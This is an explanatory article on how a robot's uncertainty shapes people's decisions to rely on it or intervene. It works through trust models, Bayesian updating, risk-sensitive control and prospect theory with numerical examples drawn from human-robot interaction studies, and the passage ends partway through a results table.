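# How a Robot's Uncertainty Changes Human Decisions, and How Controllers Can Account for It

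## How a robot's uncertainty reaches a person's decisions

Human-robot interaction is the study of people and robots that share a space or a task, such as a mechanic beside an assembly arm, a driver in an automated car or a patient with an assistive arm. These robots may be uncertain about their surroundings, their own ability or what people want, and that uncertainty changes how they move and perform. The people nearby see the movement and the results but rarely the uncertainty itself, and they have to decide whether to let the robot carry on, correct it or take over. Their decision changes the situation the robot faces next. Research on this loop draws on control engineering for the mathematics of acting under uncertainty, and on the psychology of automation for studies, dating back to the 1980s, of why people rely too much on some machines and refuse to use others.

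*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) describes a laboratory task in which a robot arm clears a table of three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time the arm reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or pick the object up themselves. In one study, the robot could handle everything on the table, but people new to the robot stopped it from moving the glass because they feared the glass would fall and break.

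### When stepping in makes sense

The experimenters told participants in advance what each outcome was worth to the team. The last row follows from the other three.

| | Bottle | Can of fish | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Belief in success needed to stay put | none | 0.67 | 0.75 |

If a person thinks the robot will succeed with probability b, staying put while it reaches for the glass is worth 3b − 9(1 − b) = 12b − 9 on average. Stepping in is worth 0, so a person who cares only about the score should let the robot proceed if b is above 0.75 and stop it if b is below. For the can, staying put is worth 2b − 4(1 − b) = 6b − 4, so the threshold is two thirds. In general, with a gain G from success and a loss L from failure, the threshold is L / (G + L). A host who would feel a broken heirloom as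 a loss of 27, with the gain still 3, should let the robot proceed only if b is above 0.9.

The bottle is different because dropping it carries no penalty. It is sealed, so the person can pick it up off the floor. Staying put is therefore worth exactly b, which is never negative, and even someone who fully expects the robot to drop the bottle loses nothing by letting it try.

The newcomers who stopped the robot at the glass may have reasoned well from a wrong belief. Anyone who thinks the robot has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding should stop it, and the newcomers had seen too little of it to correct that estimate.

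### Whose uncertainty

A robot clearing away a glass may be uncertain about exactly where the glass is, whether its grip will hold, or whether the person wants the glass cleared at all. The person's uncertainty is about how the robot will move, what it can do, or what it is trying to do. When the two are in physical contact, the person's uncertainty also comes from unpredictable task dynamics and from not knowing what the robot senses, according to *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2025).

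A person can be uncertain about a robot's ability when the robot is not, and vice versa. Chen and colleagues' newcomers were unsure of a robot that was fully capable. In the opposite case, a robot's software might estimate a 0.5 chance of handling a glass successfully, while a person who has watched it clear bottles all morning puts the chance at 0.9. The person expects to gain 1.8 by not intervening, but if the robot's estimate is right, they will lose 3 on average.

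A robot's estimate reaches a person only indirectly, through the robot's behaviour, its results, or a confidence signal, which is anything the robot uses to show how sure it is, such as a number, a word or a hesitation. Behaviour is the most ambiguous of these. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) describes how a robot unsure of a glass's position may look again with its camera or creep forward until it feels the glass in its gripper. Someone across the table might just as easily attribute the creeping to a weak motor or a speed limit.

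A robot's uncertainty about a person's goals also changes that person's behaviour. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes a kitchen robot that cannot tell whether its partner is making salad or stew. The robot finishes fetching the ingredients that both dishes share but adds none of them to the bowl or the pan, so that the partner's next move, adding kale to one or the other, shows which dish they are making. The partner faces this choice at that moment because the robot was unsure.

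Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, lists a robot's goals, reward function and level of uncertainty among the things that observers try to infer, and treats helping them infer correctly as part of the robot's planning problem. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026) points out that the robot safety standard ISO 10218-2:2025 has requirements for speed, separation distance and contact force, but that these requirements do not specify how a robot should communicate its intent or confidence to the people beside it.

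### The loop in symbols

Three lines describe the exchange. A prime marks the next moment, a_R is the robot's action and a_H the person's.

s′ = f(s, a_R, a_H)

a_H is drawn from π_H(a_H | s, a_R, b)

b′ = update(b; s, a_R, a_H, s′)

In the first line, s is the physical state (the arm, the objects, the person's hand) and f is the physics that determines the next state from the current state and both actions. The second line is the person's policy, which gives the probability of each action given the state, the move the robot has just begun, and b, the person's belief about the robot. The third line updates that belief based on what the robot did and what happened as a result. The robot's uncertainty enters through a_R, which includes any signal, and through the success or failure recorded in s′, so it has no separate symbol.

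Bayes' rule is the standard form of the update. It multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observed outcome under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a newcomer thinks the robot is equally likely to be deft, succeeding nine times in ten, or clumsy, succeeding five times in ten, whatever the object. The newcomer's belief in success is 0.70, which is too low to let the robot move the glass. If the robot first moves a bottle successfully, the products are 0.45 for deft and 0.25 for clumsy, so the probability of deft rises to 0.64 and the belief in success rises to just under 0.76, which is high enough to let it move the glass. If the robot drops the bottle, the belief falls to 0.57. People do not update this neatly, and a bottle is weak evidence about a glass, but the direction of the effect is what matters for the controller.

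Control engineers often treat what they cannot command as a disturbance with known statistics, such as wind on a drone, which the controller tolerates. A controller that treats the person this way drops both a_R and b from the second line. It records that people stop it at glasses and treats this as a fixed property of glasses. With one bottle and one glass on the table, a robot that never fails and the newcomer above, such a controller predicts a total of 1 for either order. The team does earn 1 if the robot starts with the glass, because the newcomer steps in. But if the robot starts with the bottle, the newcomer sees it succeed and doesn't step in for the glass, so the team earns 4. The mistake is also hard to detect, because a robot that always starts with the glass keeps collecting interventions that agree with its statistics.

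Self-driving cars have the same problem. Dragan writes that planners that treat other drivers as moving obstacles never get to merge on a busy highway and get stuck at four-way stops, because they ignore that a driver will slow down for a car that starts to merge. Her group's alternative assumes that the driver takes the robot's plan as given and responds with whatever serves the driver best, so the person's policy depends on a_R again. The belief is still fixed, however. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) argue that this is why such methods become less effective with repetition, since a driver who has yielded to several merges may begin to accelerate and block the car. Conditioning the forecast on the robot's action also requires the planner to track which response goes with which action. *CARE* (2026),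 on robots that transport things under human guidance, notes that different candidate actions may correspond to different human responses, and aims to keep the response the planner evaluated matched to the command the robot executes.

The simple model, with its fixed forecast of what the person will do, still works nearly as well when the person neither notices the robot nor cares what it does. Sagheb and colleagues restrict their theory to settings where each side's reward depends on what the other does and the person is willing to change course.

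### Predicting someone who is only roughly rational

An ambitious designer might compute what two fully rational players would do in this game. Dragan gives three reasons against it. The computation is intractable. When the two rewards differ, the game has many equilibria (pairs of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone), and no one can say which of them the person has in mind. And people do not make everyday decisions that way. Most of the field settles for something cruder, a noisily rational person, for whom better actions are exponentially more likely:

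P(a_H | s) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a_H))

Here Q is the value of an action, meaning the total reward the person can expect to follow from it, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best action. *Human irrationality* (2021) explains that the choice is uniformly random at β = 0 and becomes perfect as β grows without limit. With two options, only the difference between their values affects the choice. In the glass example, the person stays put with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β(12b − 9))). For a person with b = 0.8, staying put is slightly better than the alternative, by 0.6. That person stays put half the time at β = 0, about 65 per cent of the time at β = 1 and about 95 per cent at β = 5.

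Chen and colleagues use this rule with β in effect set to 1. At that setting, a person certain of the robot's success would leave the glass to it 95 per cent of the time but a bottle only 73 per cent, because so little is at stake with the bottle. A single β does not separate carelessness from indifference.

The formula has a justification beyond convenience. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives it from satisficing, which means settling for an option that is good enough. If we assume only that a person's choices fall short of the best by a given amount on average, we get this distribution, with a smaller β for a larger shortfall. The objection is that people's errors are systematic. *Human irrationality* also models people who are short-sighted, who overrate good outcomes or who weigh losses more heavily than gains. If a dropped glass feels twice as bad as its score, the break-even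 belief moves from 0.75 to about 0.86, and random noise around the old threshold cannot reproduce that shift. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that there are other plausible models of noisy choice besides the exponential form. Marketing researchers, for example, commonly assume that people pick the option with the highest value after the values are randomly perturbed. The paper calls for richer models of bounded rationality whenever the aim is to infer what people want from what they do.

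*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) interprets β more modestly, as a description of the robot's model rather than the person. β is low when the model explains the person's movements badly. The paper also assumes that the person does not react to the robot, so a falling β can show that people are behaving unexpectedly, but not that the robot's behavior is the cause.

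### What the robot cannot see

The robot cannot directly observe the person's belief b and has to infer it. The usual tool is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of sequential choice in which part of the state is hidden. A POMDP specifies the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the rewards, and the observations that give information about the hidden part. The robot keeps its own belief, a probability distribution over the hidden part, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each observation. Its policy maps that belief and the visible state to an action. In Chen and colleagues' trust-POMDP, the hidden part is the person's trust.

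Their choice rule determines how much the robot learns from what the person does. Suppose the robot thinks the person's confidence in it is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.6. It reaches for the glass and the person stays put. A person at 0.9 does that 86 per cent of the time and a person at 0.6 only 14 per cent, so the robot can now be 86 per cent sure that the person is at 0.9. If it had reached for a bottle instead, the two figures would have been 71 and 65 per cent, and the robot's estimate would have risen only from 50 to 52 per cent. Reaching for a bottle is the safest way to earn confidence, but the robot learns almost nothing from it about how much confidence the person has. A POMDP solver weighs this trade-off automatically, because it values each action for the information it provides as well as for its reward. However, the computation required grows quickly with the number of hidden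 quantities, and the robot's inference will be wrong if the choice rule is wrong.

### Trust, and the act of relying

The number b concerns one robot and one object, but psychologists use a broader notion of trust. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the act of letting the machine do the task or following its advice. Researchers can observe reliance but not trust, as Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) note in *Trust in automated vehicles*. A person who leaves a bottle to the robot has relied on it, but an observer can infer almost nothing about trust from that act. A person who trusts the robot may still pick up the glass because, on Lee and See's account, the decision also depends on workload, perceived risk, the effort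 of engaging the machine and self-confidence (confidence in doing the task without it).

Whether the bottle involves trust depends on the definition. Lee and See's definition requires vulnerability, so it hardly applies when nothing is at stake. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, deliberately define trust more broadly, as confidence in an entity, so a person can trust a machine to finish a job even when its failure would do them no harm. For the bottle, the narrower definition has the advantage of explaining why people who doubt the robot still let it proceed.

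Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the machine can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the machine's abilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They also consider how specific trust is. For example, someone who rates the robot the same for bottles and for glasses may be right about its average ability but misjudge how well it handles each.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguish misuse, which is overreliance on a machine where it fails, from disuse, which is neglect of a machine where it would succeed. (They reserve "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a function without regard to the people who must work with it.) Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.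 Their example of disuse is operators in some paper mills, who rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

Let p be the robot's true chance of success with the glass. Leaving the glass to a robot with p = 0.5 is misuse and loses 3 on average. Stopping a robot with p = 0.95 is disuse and gives up an average gain of 2.4. Poor calibration need not lead to either. A person who rates the second robot at 0.8 underrates it but still makes the right decision, because both numbers are above 0.75, the threshold for leaving the glass to the robot. More trust does not always help. Walker and colleagues criticize some researchers for still aiming for maximum trust regardless of the technology, and argue that trust should instead match the machine's reliability in the situation at hand.

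### Six places where the message can go wrong

The symbols above leave out much of what happens in an "update". *Understanding the Uncertainty Loop of Human-Robot Interaction* (Leusmann, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a loop of six steps for robots that converse with people. Three are the person's ability to read the uncertainty that a robot expresses, the person's own uncertainty about what to do, and the person's ability to express it, for instance with a shrug or a filler word. In the other three, the robot detects the person's uncertainty, is uncertain itself, and expresses its own uncertainty.

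The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. It is useful because it distinguishes between a robot being uncertain, the robot showing its uncertainty, and a person understanding what it shows. For example, a robot that estimates a 50% chance of handling the glass successfully may slow its arm as a warning, but a person may think the robot is just being careful and not intervene.

Measuring a robot's own uncertainty is harder than Leusmann and colleagues make it seem. They write that it can be "measured" directly, as the accuracy of a prediction, though they acknowledge that errors occur when predicted accuracy is high. A robot that reports a predicted accuracy of 0.9 but succeeds half the time will mislead even a person who interprets that number correctly. Their diagram also leaves out results and stakes, so it would look the same for a bottle as for a glass.

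## How people act when a machine may help or hinder them

The break-even rule for the wine glass describes someone who cares only about the average score, but many people also dislike surprises. Suppose a robot helps a person lift crates. A good lift takes the person 2 units of effort, and a bad lift, in which the robot pulls the wrong way, takes 6. If the two are equally likely, lifting with the robot takes 4 units on average, compared with a steady 4.5 for lifting alone. Someone who hates being pulled the wrong way may still lift alone. Control engineers model this by adding a penalty for unpredictability to the average effort. Behavioural economists instead model how people perceive gains, losses and probabilities.

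### A charge for unpredictability

An ordinary optimal controller minimises the expected cost E[C]. A risk-sensitive controller minimises

J = (1/θ) ln E[exp(θC)]

The exponential magnifies large costs before the averaging, so when θ is positive the bad outcomes dominate and the controller is risk-averse. When θ is negative the good outcomes dominate and it is risk-seeking. As θ approaches zero, J becomes the expected cost. For small θ,

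J ≈ E[C] + (θ/2) · Var[C]

The cost of lifting a crate with the robot has a variance of 4. At θ = 0.1, both formulas give a cost of 4.2, so the person still accepts the help. At θ = 0.5, the approximation gives 5 and the exact formula gives 4.87, so the person lifts the crate alone.

It is hard to detect this attitude in someone's movements, because a risk-averse person and a person who just values accuracy may both correct errors firmly. A simplified example shows a way round the problem. A ball lies at distance x from a target. The player pushes it by u, and then a random knock w with variance σ² moves it again. The cost is q(x + u + w)² + ru², which combines the final miss with the effort of pushing. A player who minimises expected cost cancels a fraction q/(q + r) of the distance. The variance σ² doesn't appear in that fraction, because bigger knocks make the score worse without giving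 any reason to push differently. A risk-sensitive player acts as if q were

q′ = q / (1 − 2θqσ²)

With q = r = 1 and θ = 0.25, the risk-sensitive player cancels 53 per cent of the distance when σ² is 0.2 and 67 per cent when σ² is 1. The risk-neutral player cancels half in both cases.

Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert (2010) used this difference in *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Feedback Control Accounts for Sensorimotor Behavior under Uncertainty*. Their participants steered a randomly drifting virtual ball towards a target and lost points for the final miss and for the control they used. The experimenters varied the drift and the relative penalties for misses and control. As the drift grew, participants changed their strategy in the pessimistic direction, as a risk-averse controller would.

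This is good evidence that people aren't risk-neutral about points, but it doesn't show why. Someone who feels that losing 20 points is more than twice as bad as losing 10 would behave in much the same way by minimising the average of how bad the losses feel. The exponential objective is mathematically a curved cost of this kind.

### Tensing against an unpredictable load

People holding a machine can also prepare for surprises by tensing their muscles. Muscles can only pull, so each joint has opposing sets. Tensing both sets at once, which physiologists call co-contraction, produces little net movement but makes the joint stiffer. A stiff joint resists a knock immediately, whereas a reflex or a deliberate correction comes after a delay.

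In *Impedance control and internal model formation when reaching in a randomly varying dynamical environment* (Takahashi, Scheidt and Reinkensmeyer, 2001), a robot pushed on participants' hands as they reached, and the strength of the push varied randomly from one reach to the next around a fixed average. Participants learned to cancel the average push, and they also stiffened their arms against the variation. When the robot stopped pushing, their hands veered off course less than they did after practice with a constant push, which is evidence that they had stiffened their arms.

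A short calculation shows why a person should stiffen against the unpredictable part of a load. An unexpected load F displaces a joint of stiffness K by F/K. If the load's standard deviation is σ, the person wants to minimise qσ²/K² + rK², where q weights the squared displacement and rK² is the penalty for staying tense. The best stiffness satisfies K⁴ = qσ²/r, so doubling σ raises it by about 41 per cent. Even a risk-neutral person should tense up, because stiffness reduces the displacement, whereas the player in the ball example could do nothing to reduce the final knock. A designer who measures a tense arm therefore can't conclude that its owner is risk-averse.

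How much people tense also depends on whose information is poor. In *Interacting humans and robots can improve sensory prediction by adapting their viscoelasticity*, Cheng, Eden and colleagues (2024) analyse an experiment in which 22 pairs of people tracked a moving target with wrist handles joined by a virtual elastic band. Each person saw the target either as a sharp disk or as a shifting cloud of eight dots. People tensed more when their partner saw the cloud and less when they saw it themselves. Their own view had the larger effect.

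The explanation is that a stiff wrist keeps a person's movement close to their own plan. This helps when the partner's pulls are misleading, but hurts when the person sees the target poorly and the partner has better information. Cheng and colleagues reproduce the pattern with a model that minimises tracking error plus the effort of staying stiff. They tuned three of the model's parameters to the same data, so the match shows that the explanation is workable, but it is weaker evidence than a correct prediction of new data would have been.

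### Refusing help that pays on average

Variance treats a pleasant surprise and a nasty one alike. Cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman set out in *Advances in prospect theory* (1992), treats them differently. It measures outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what the person has or expects. The value function, with the median parameters from their experiment, is

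v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 · (−x)^0.88 for losses

The factor 2.25 is loss aversion: a loss feels a little over twice as large as an equal gain. The exponent makes each further unit of gain or loss matter slightly less. A second function turns probabilities into decision weights:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. Both curves give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. (When there are several gains or several losses, the theory applies w to cumulative probabilities, such as the chance of gaining at least a given amount, and takes differences. That is the "cumulative" in its name.)

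Suppose a robot has a 0.9 probability of helping, which yields a gain of 1, and a 0.1 probability of hindering, which yields a loss of 3. Working alone is the reference point and is worth 0.

| | Robot helps | Robot hinders |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | +1 | −3 |
| Probability | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Value to the person | 1.00 | −5.92 |
| Decision weight | 0.712 | 0.170 |
| Weight times value | 0.712 | −1.007 |

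The expected value of the help is 0.9 − 0.3 = +0.6, so someone who goes by averages accepts it. Someone who decides by prospect value refuses it, because its prospect value is about −0.29.

The refusal results from loss aversion and distorted probabilities acting together. With the same value function but true probabilities, the help has a value of about +0.31. With distorted probabilities but without the loss-aversion factor of 2.25, its value is about +0.26. The two effects together also mean that the robot must perform much better before the person accepts its help. It needs to help 75 per cent of the time by expected value, but about 94 per cent by prospect value.

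The exponential objective can produce the same refusal once θ exceeds about 0.51. The variance approximation puts that threshold at 0.83 because variance ignores how lopsided the gamble is. Prospect theory differs because it values outcomes relative to a reference point. For a person who has come to take the robot's help for granted, a helpful robot is worth 0, working alone is a certain loss of 1, and a hindering robot is a loss of 4. Working alone now has a value of −2.25 and keeping the robot about −1.30, so they keep it. If the theory is right, a person could refuse a robot at first but keep the same robot later, once they have come to expect its help.

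The parameters came from 25 graduate students choosing between gambles for money, and they may not apply when the stakes are effort, bruises or spilled coffee.

### A robot that plans for cautious people

The practical question for a robot is whether a model of this kind predicts its partner better. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, compared it with the noisily rational model, which takes probabilities and rewards at face value. That model can never put the worse of two options above 50 per cent, whatever its β. For the robot above, it predicts that people accept the help about 65 per cent of the time at β = 1. With prospect values in the same formula the figure is 43 per cent. (Kwon and colleagues also rescale the decision weights to sum to one, which would move the −0.29 to about −0.33.)

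Their driving study asked 30 people online to imagine approaching a yellow light on the way to return a rental car. Running a red light meant a $500 ticket, and stopping meant a fine for returning the car late. The light turned red either 95 or 5 per cent of the time. Some questions gave no probability, some stated it, and some conveyed it through experience, such as by saying that the light had turned red for 19 of the last 380 cars that accelerated. Participants answered once with eight seconds per question and once without a time limit.

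Most people stopped in every condition, although going by expected cost, stopping was right at 95 per cent but wrong at 5 per cent. They hadn't simply misunderstood the task, because they chose correctly 93 per cent of the time in separate questions where one option was far better. Risk changed their choices when the options' expected costs were close.

Kwon and colleagues scored each model by the log of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far predicted choice frequencies are from observed ones, so lower scores are better. The prospect-theory model scored −5.7 and the noisily rational model −3.3. The prospect-theory model's advantage came entirely from the 5 per cent condition.

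A second study used a task in which a person and a real robot arm stacked cups into either a stable tower worth 20 points, which never fell, or an unstable one worth 105, which collapsed 80 per cent of the time. The unstable tower was therefore worth 21 points on average, one more than the stable one. Most of the 50 people who answered online after watching videos of successes and collapses preferred the stable tower. The prospect-theory model scored −8.7 and the noisily rational model −1.3.

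These scores make the theory look stronger than it is. The noisily rational model cannot predict that most people will choose the worse option, while a model with several extra parameters can match almost any split between two options. In the online study, the researchers also scored both models on the same choices they had used to fit them. In a simulation in the same paper, the flexible model also fitted drivers who wrongly ran the light instead of wrongly stopping. The very small p-values are weaker evidence than they seem, too. The test for the 50 online participants has 29 degrees of freedom, which matches the 30 sets of parameters the researchers sampled while fitting, so it seems to measure the stability of the fit and provides little information about how people vary.

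People's choices in the cup task don't fit the theory's usual parameters. With the 1992 medians, a certain 20 points has a value of about 14.0 and a 20 per cent chance of 105 points has a value of about 15.7, because the weighting function raises 20 per cent to 26 per cent. The standard theory therefore predicts that people will take the gamble, but they mostly didn't. The robot predicted their choices well because it had learned new parameters from people doing this task.

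In the laboratory, ten people each practised ten times and then built one tower with each version of the robot. They chose the stable tower in 75 per cent of trials. The noisily rational robot predicted that they would choose the unstable one, so it kept reaching for the cup the person wanted and then had to replan. The other robot predicted that they would be cautious and fetched a cup that fitted the stable tower. Teams finished faster with this second robot (t = 2.89). Its arm also travelled a shorter distance, but that result is borderline (t = 2.24, when a two-sided test with ten people needs 2.26 for significance at the 5 per cent level). Participants rated the second robot as more efficient, but their preference for working with it was not significant at that level.

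The robot predicted the person's caution and made use of that prediction, without being cautious itself. This required the values of the rewards and probabilities the person faced, which a robot in a kitchen or on a road will often have to estimate.

### Ten people holding a handle

*Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, a December 2025 pilot, tested the choices people made while holding a robot rather than while reading about a yellow light. Ten participants held the handle of a robot that moved over a table. On each trial, the robot would either carry the handle forward to a target 25 centimetres away or shove it to the left. A screen showed the probability of a shove, which was 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent and stayed the same throughout each block of trials. Before a countdown ended, participants chose either to relax or to press rightwards in advance. They then had half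 a second to reach the target, which was too little time to react to what the robot did.

The experimenters set the robot's shove at 80 per cent of the most force each person could hold for three seconds, so that pressing in advance would take real effort. Participants who relaxed reached the target only if the robot helped, while those who pressed were meant to reach it whether the robot helped or shoved.

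Five people pressed nearly every time, even when a shove was unlikely. One explained, "I trust myself more than the robot, so I always compensate in advance". The other five pressed more often as a shove became more likely. When the probability was 10 per cent, they typically pressed on fewer than one trial in ten, and when it was 90 per cent, more than half of them pressed on more than nine in ten. The researchers interpreted this as people underestimating rare shoves and overestimating common ones, broadly in line with prospect theory.

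That reading is doubtful for two reasons. The standard weighting curve bends the other way, since it inflates small probabilities and shrinks large ones. And the pattern needs no misperception. In the pilot's model a success is worth 1, a failure costs 1 and pressing costs C in effort, so pressing beats relaxing by

2π(p) − C

where π(p) is the perceived probability of a shove. Take someone who perceives probabilities exactly, with π(p) = p, and for whom C is 1.2. Pressing pays off only above a 60 per cent chance of a shove. A perfect chooser would never press at 10 per cent and always press at 90. A slightly noisy one (with β = 4) would press on about 2 and 92 per cent of trials. This person looks as if they under-react and over-react, but they are only comparing effort with risk.

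The model comparison also showed no benefit from distorting the probabilities that was detectable in data from ten people. The researchers fitted a logistic regression, a standard S-shaped curve that relates the displayed probability to the chance of pressing. The formula above reduces to this regression when π(p) = p and choice is noisily rational. The regression fitted about as well as prospect theory did. The fitted curvature also shifted a lot when the researchers changed the starting values of the search, and they say they cannot claim that prospect theory applies directly.

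The pilot supports the idea that people make these decisions in different ways: five always brace and five weigh the odds. An average would describe neither group well. Confirming this difference would take a larger sample and a better order of trials. The probabilities rose or fell steadily from block to block, some of those who always pressed had behaved differently in their first block, and some participants said they based their choices on earlier trials. An informative follow-up would mix the probabilities from trial to trial and use pay-offs for which prospect theory and plain effort-weighing predict different choices.

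### Partners who are hard to read

Usually a person has to work out what a partner will do without being shown a probability, while the partner is working out the same about them. Game theorists study this with the stag hunt, in which each of two hunters can catch a rabbit alone, but they can catch a stag only together. In one version, hunting a rabbit has a cost of 5 whatever the other hunter does. Hunting the stag has a cost of 1 if both do it and 10 for a hunter who does it alone. Both hunting the stag and both hunting rabbits are Nash equilibria.

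The more risk-averse a hunter is, the surer they must be of their partner before they cooperate. A hunter who minimises expected cost goes for the stag if the probability that the partner will do the same is above 0.56. Under the exponential objective, this threshold is 0.76 for a risk-averse hunter with θ = 0.2 and 0.34 for a risk-seeking one with θ = −0.2.

In *The effect of model uncertainty on cooperation in sensorimotor interactions*, Grau-Moya, Hez and colleagues (2013) studied how players' doubt about their own model of a partner affects cooperation. A player can resolve this doubt pessimistically, by leaning towards the worst case, or optimistically. In their simulations, optimistic players were much more likely to end up cooperating. They then had people play a movement version of the game against a virtual partner, with the pay-offs felt as forces opposing the hand. People cooperated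 more or less depending on the virtual partner's risk attitude, and their first moves already showed biases of their own. This adjustment matters to designers because a machine that hedges against its partner can lead the partner to hedge too, which makes the machine's pessimism look justified.

While Grau-Moya and colleagues varied the partner's attitude, Chackochan and Sanguineti (2019), in *Incomplete information about the partner affects the development of collaborative strategies*, varied how much each person could find out about their partner. They connected the two people in each of 15 pairs with a virtual spring. Both partners moved between the same start and end points, but each had to pass through a different point on the way and could not see their partner's point. They also had to keep the spring force low, which they could do best by taking the same path through both points.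 Five pairs could only feel the spring, five also saw an arrow showing its force, and five saw the partner's cursor.

Pairs who saw the cursor learned faster and came closer to the Nash equilibrium, in which both people pass each point at about the same time and neither pulls the other. Pairs who could only feel the spring ended up taking turns, with each person leading towards their own point and letting the partner pull them to the other. Chackochan and Sanguineti use a model to show that pairs take turns like this when each person plans as if the partner weren't acting. Taking turns wastes some force, but neither person has to predict a partner they have little information about.

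These details are uncertain because each condition had only five pairs. The difference in roles was significant at only one of the two points, and the difference in spring force just missed the corrected threshold for significance. When asked afterwards what their partner had been doing, people gave no consistent answer. They seem to have learned to predict their partner's movements without working out the goal behind them.

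*Computational joint action* (De Vicariis, Chackochan and colleagues, 2024) turned that idea into a model. After each round, a player shifts their expectation of the partner's move part of the way toward what the partner did. The shift is a larger fraction of the gap when the player sees the partner clearly or believes the partner is erratic. The player then picks a good response to the expected move, allowing for how uncertain that expectation is.

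In simulated stag hunts with the costs given above, players settled on the stag only if they saw each other's moves clearly and believed their partner was predictable. Uncertainty about where the partner will go adds 2.25 times its variance to the cost of hunting stag. When a player sees clearly and believes the partner is predictable, the variance settles near 0.16 and adds about 0.4. If the player believes the partner is erratic, the variance settles near 10 and adds about 23, far more than the rabbit's cost of 5. Seeing more clearly hardly helps then, because a player who believes the partner is erratic can't predict much about the next move from the last one. The paper reports no stag hunt with real people.

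It reports a new experiment on the spring task, in which more information made no clear difference. The researchers moved the two points so that both orders of visiting them were equally good, and 18 pairs had to agree on an order as well as a path. In some pairs, the partners visited the points in opposite orders, then both switched at once and were still opposed, like two people sidestepping each other in a corridor. Of the 18 people who could only feel the spring, 7 learned to include their partner's point in their path, compared with 9 of the 18 who also saw the force arrow. The difference was not significant. Nobody saw their partner's cursor, which had helped most in 2019, so the experiment is a weaker test of information than it first seems.

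When De Vicariis and colleagues fitted their model to each person's movements, the results suggested that people who learned expected a less predictable partner and held less tightly to old expectations. This is surprising because cooperation in the simulated stag hunt required a belief that the partner was steady. The tasks differ, however, because hunting a stag requires confidence that the partner will turn up, whereas agreeing on an order requires giving up a wrong guess quickly. A robot that always moves predictably would help in the stag hunt, but in the ordering task it would still have to watch for a partner who has guessed wrong. The fitted values describe how learners moved, so they don't show what made them learn.

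### Assistance that allows for the person's variability

*Risk-Sensitive Optimal Feedback Control for Haptic Assistance* (Medina, Lee and Hirche, 2012) applies the exponential objective to a robot that helps a person move an object by touch. The robot predicts the person's movement and how variable it is likely to be, and treats that variability as noise in the task. According to the formula for q′, at σ² = 1 a risk-averse robot with θ = 0.25 cancels 67 per cent of the deviation from its predicted path, and a risk-seeking one with θ = −0.25 cancels 40 per cent. As uncertainty about the person grows, the risk-averse robot corrects deviations more strongly and the risk-seeking one gives way more. The labels are misleading here because giving way is often safer. If the prediction is wrong, the person must push against a robot that holds firmly to the wrong path.

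Cheng and colleagues reach a similar rule from the opposite side, with a robot that becomes less stiff when its own sensing is poor. Twelve people tracked a fast target using a wrist handle connected to the robot's handle by a virtual spring. When the robot had an accurate target signal, it held its course with a stiffness of 29 or 41 newton-metres per radian, depending on how well the person could see. When the experimenters added a 7-degree error to the signal, the robot's stiffness dropped to about 9 or 11. The comparison robot's stiffness stayed at 41 throughout.

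A spring with a stiffness of 17.2 connects the person's handle to the robot's. If the person keeps their handle exactly on the target, the robot's handle should settle between the true target and the robot's wrong estimate, at a point set by the relative stiffness of the spring and the robot. With a robot stiffness of 41, it should end up 4.9 degrees off target, and with a stiffness of 9, about 2.4 degrees, an improvement of about 2.5 degrees. The measured improvement in the robot's tracking, for people who saw the target clearly, was 2.1 degrees. Those people also used less effort than with the stiff robot, which they had to drag back to the target, and their own accuracy did not clearly change. When the robot's signal was accurate, the two controllers performed alike.

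The experimenters supplied the size of the robot's sensing error, information that few robots have. The robot's stiffness also stayed constant within each trial, so the experiment did not test whether behavior stabilizes when both partners adapt at the same time.

Variability in a person's movements need not be a problem. When someone repeatedly moves a hand between two points, the path varies from one attempt to the next, mostly in the middle, where variation does no harm, and less near the target, where it matters. A controller that pulls the hand toward a straight line throughout the movement therefore corrects harmless deviations. In *The Role of Variability in Human–Machine Interaction Experience* (August 2026), Kille, Hagemann and colleagues compared two forms of assistance with 41 people, who used a robot arm to steer a simulated 50-kilogram mass between targets. One applied strong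 corrections and strong damping throughout. The other was light for most of the movement and became firm near the target. Participants also did the task without help.

| | No help | Firm throughout | Light, then firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical sideways spread at its widest (cm) | 1.05 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Time to settle on the target (s) | 2.64 | 1.72 | 1.61 |
| Error at the target (cm) | 2.35 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
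| Usability (1 to 7) | 3.80 | 5.27 | 5.85 |
| Ease of use (1 to 7) | 3.69 | 4.92 | 5.80 |
| Sense of agency (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 5.35 | 5.46 |

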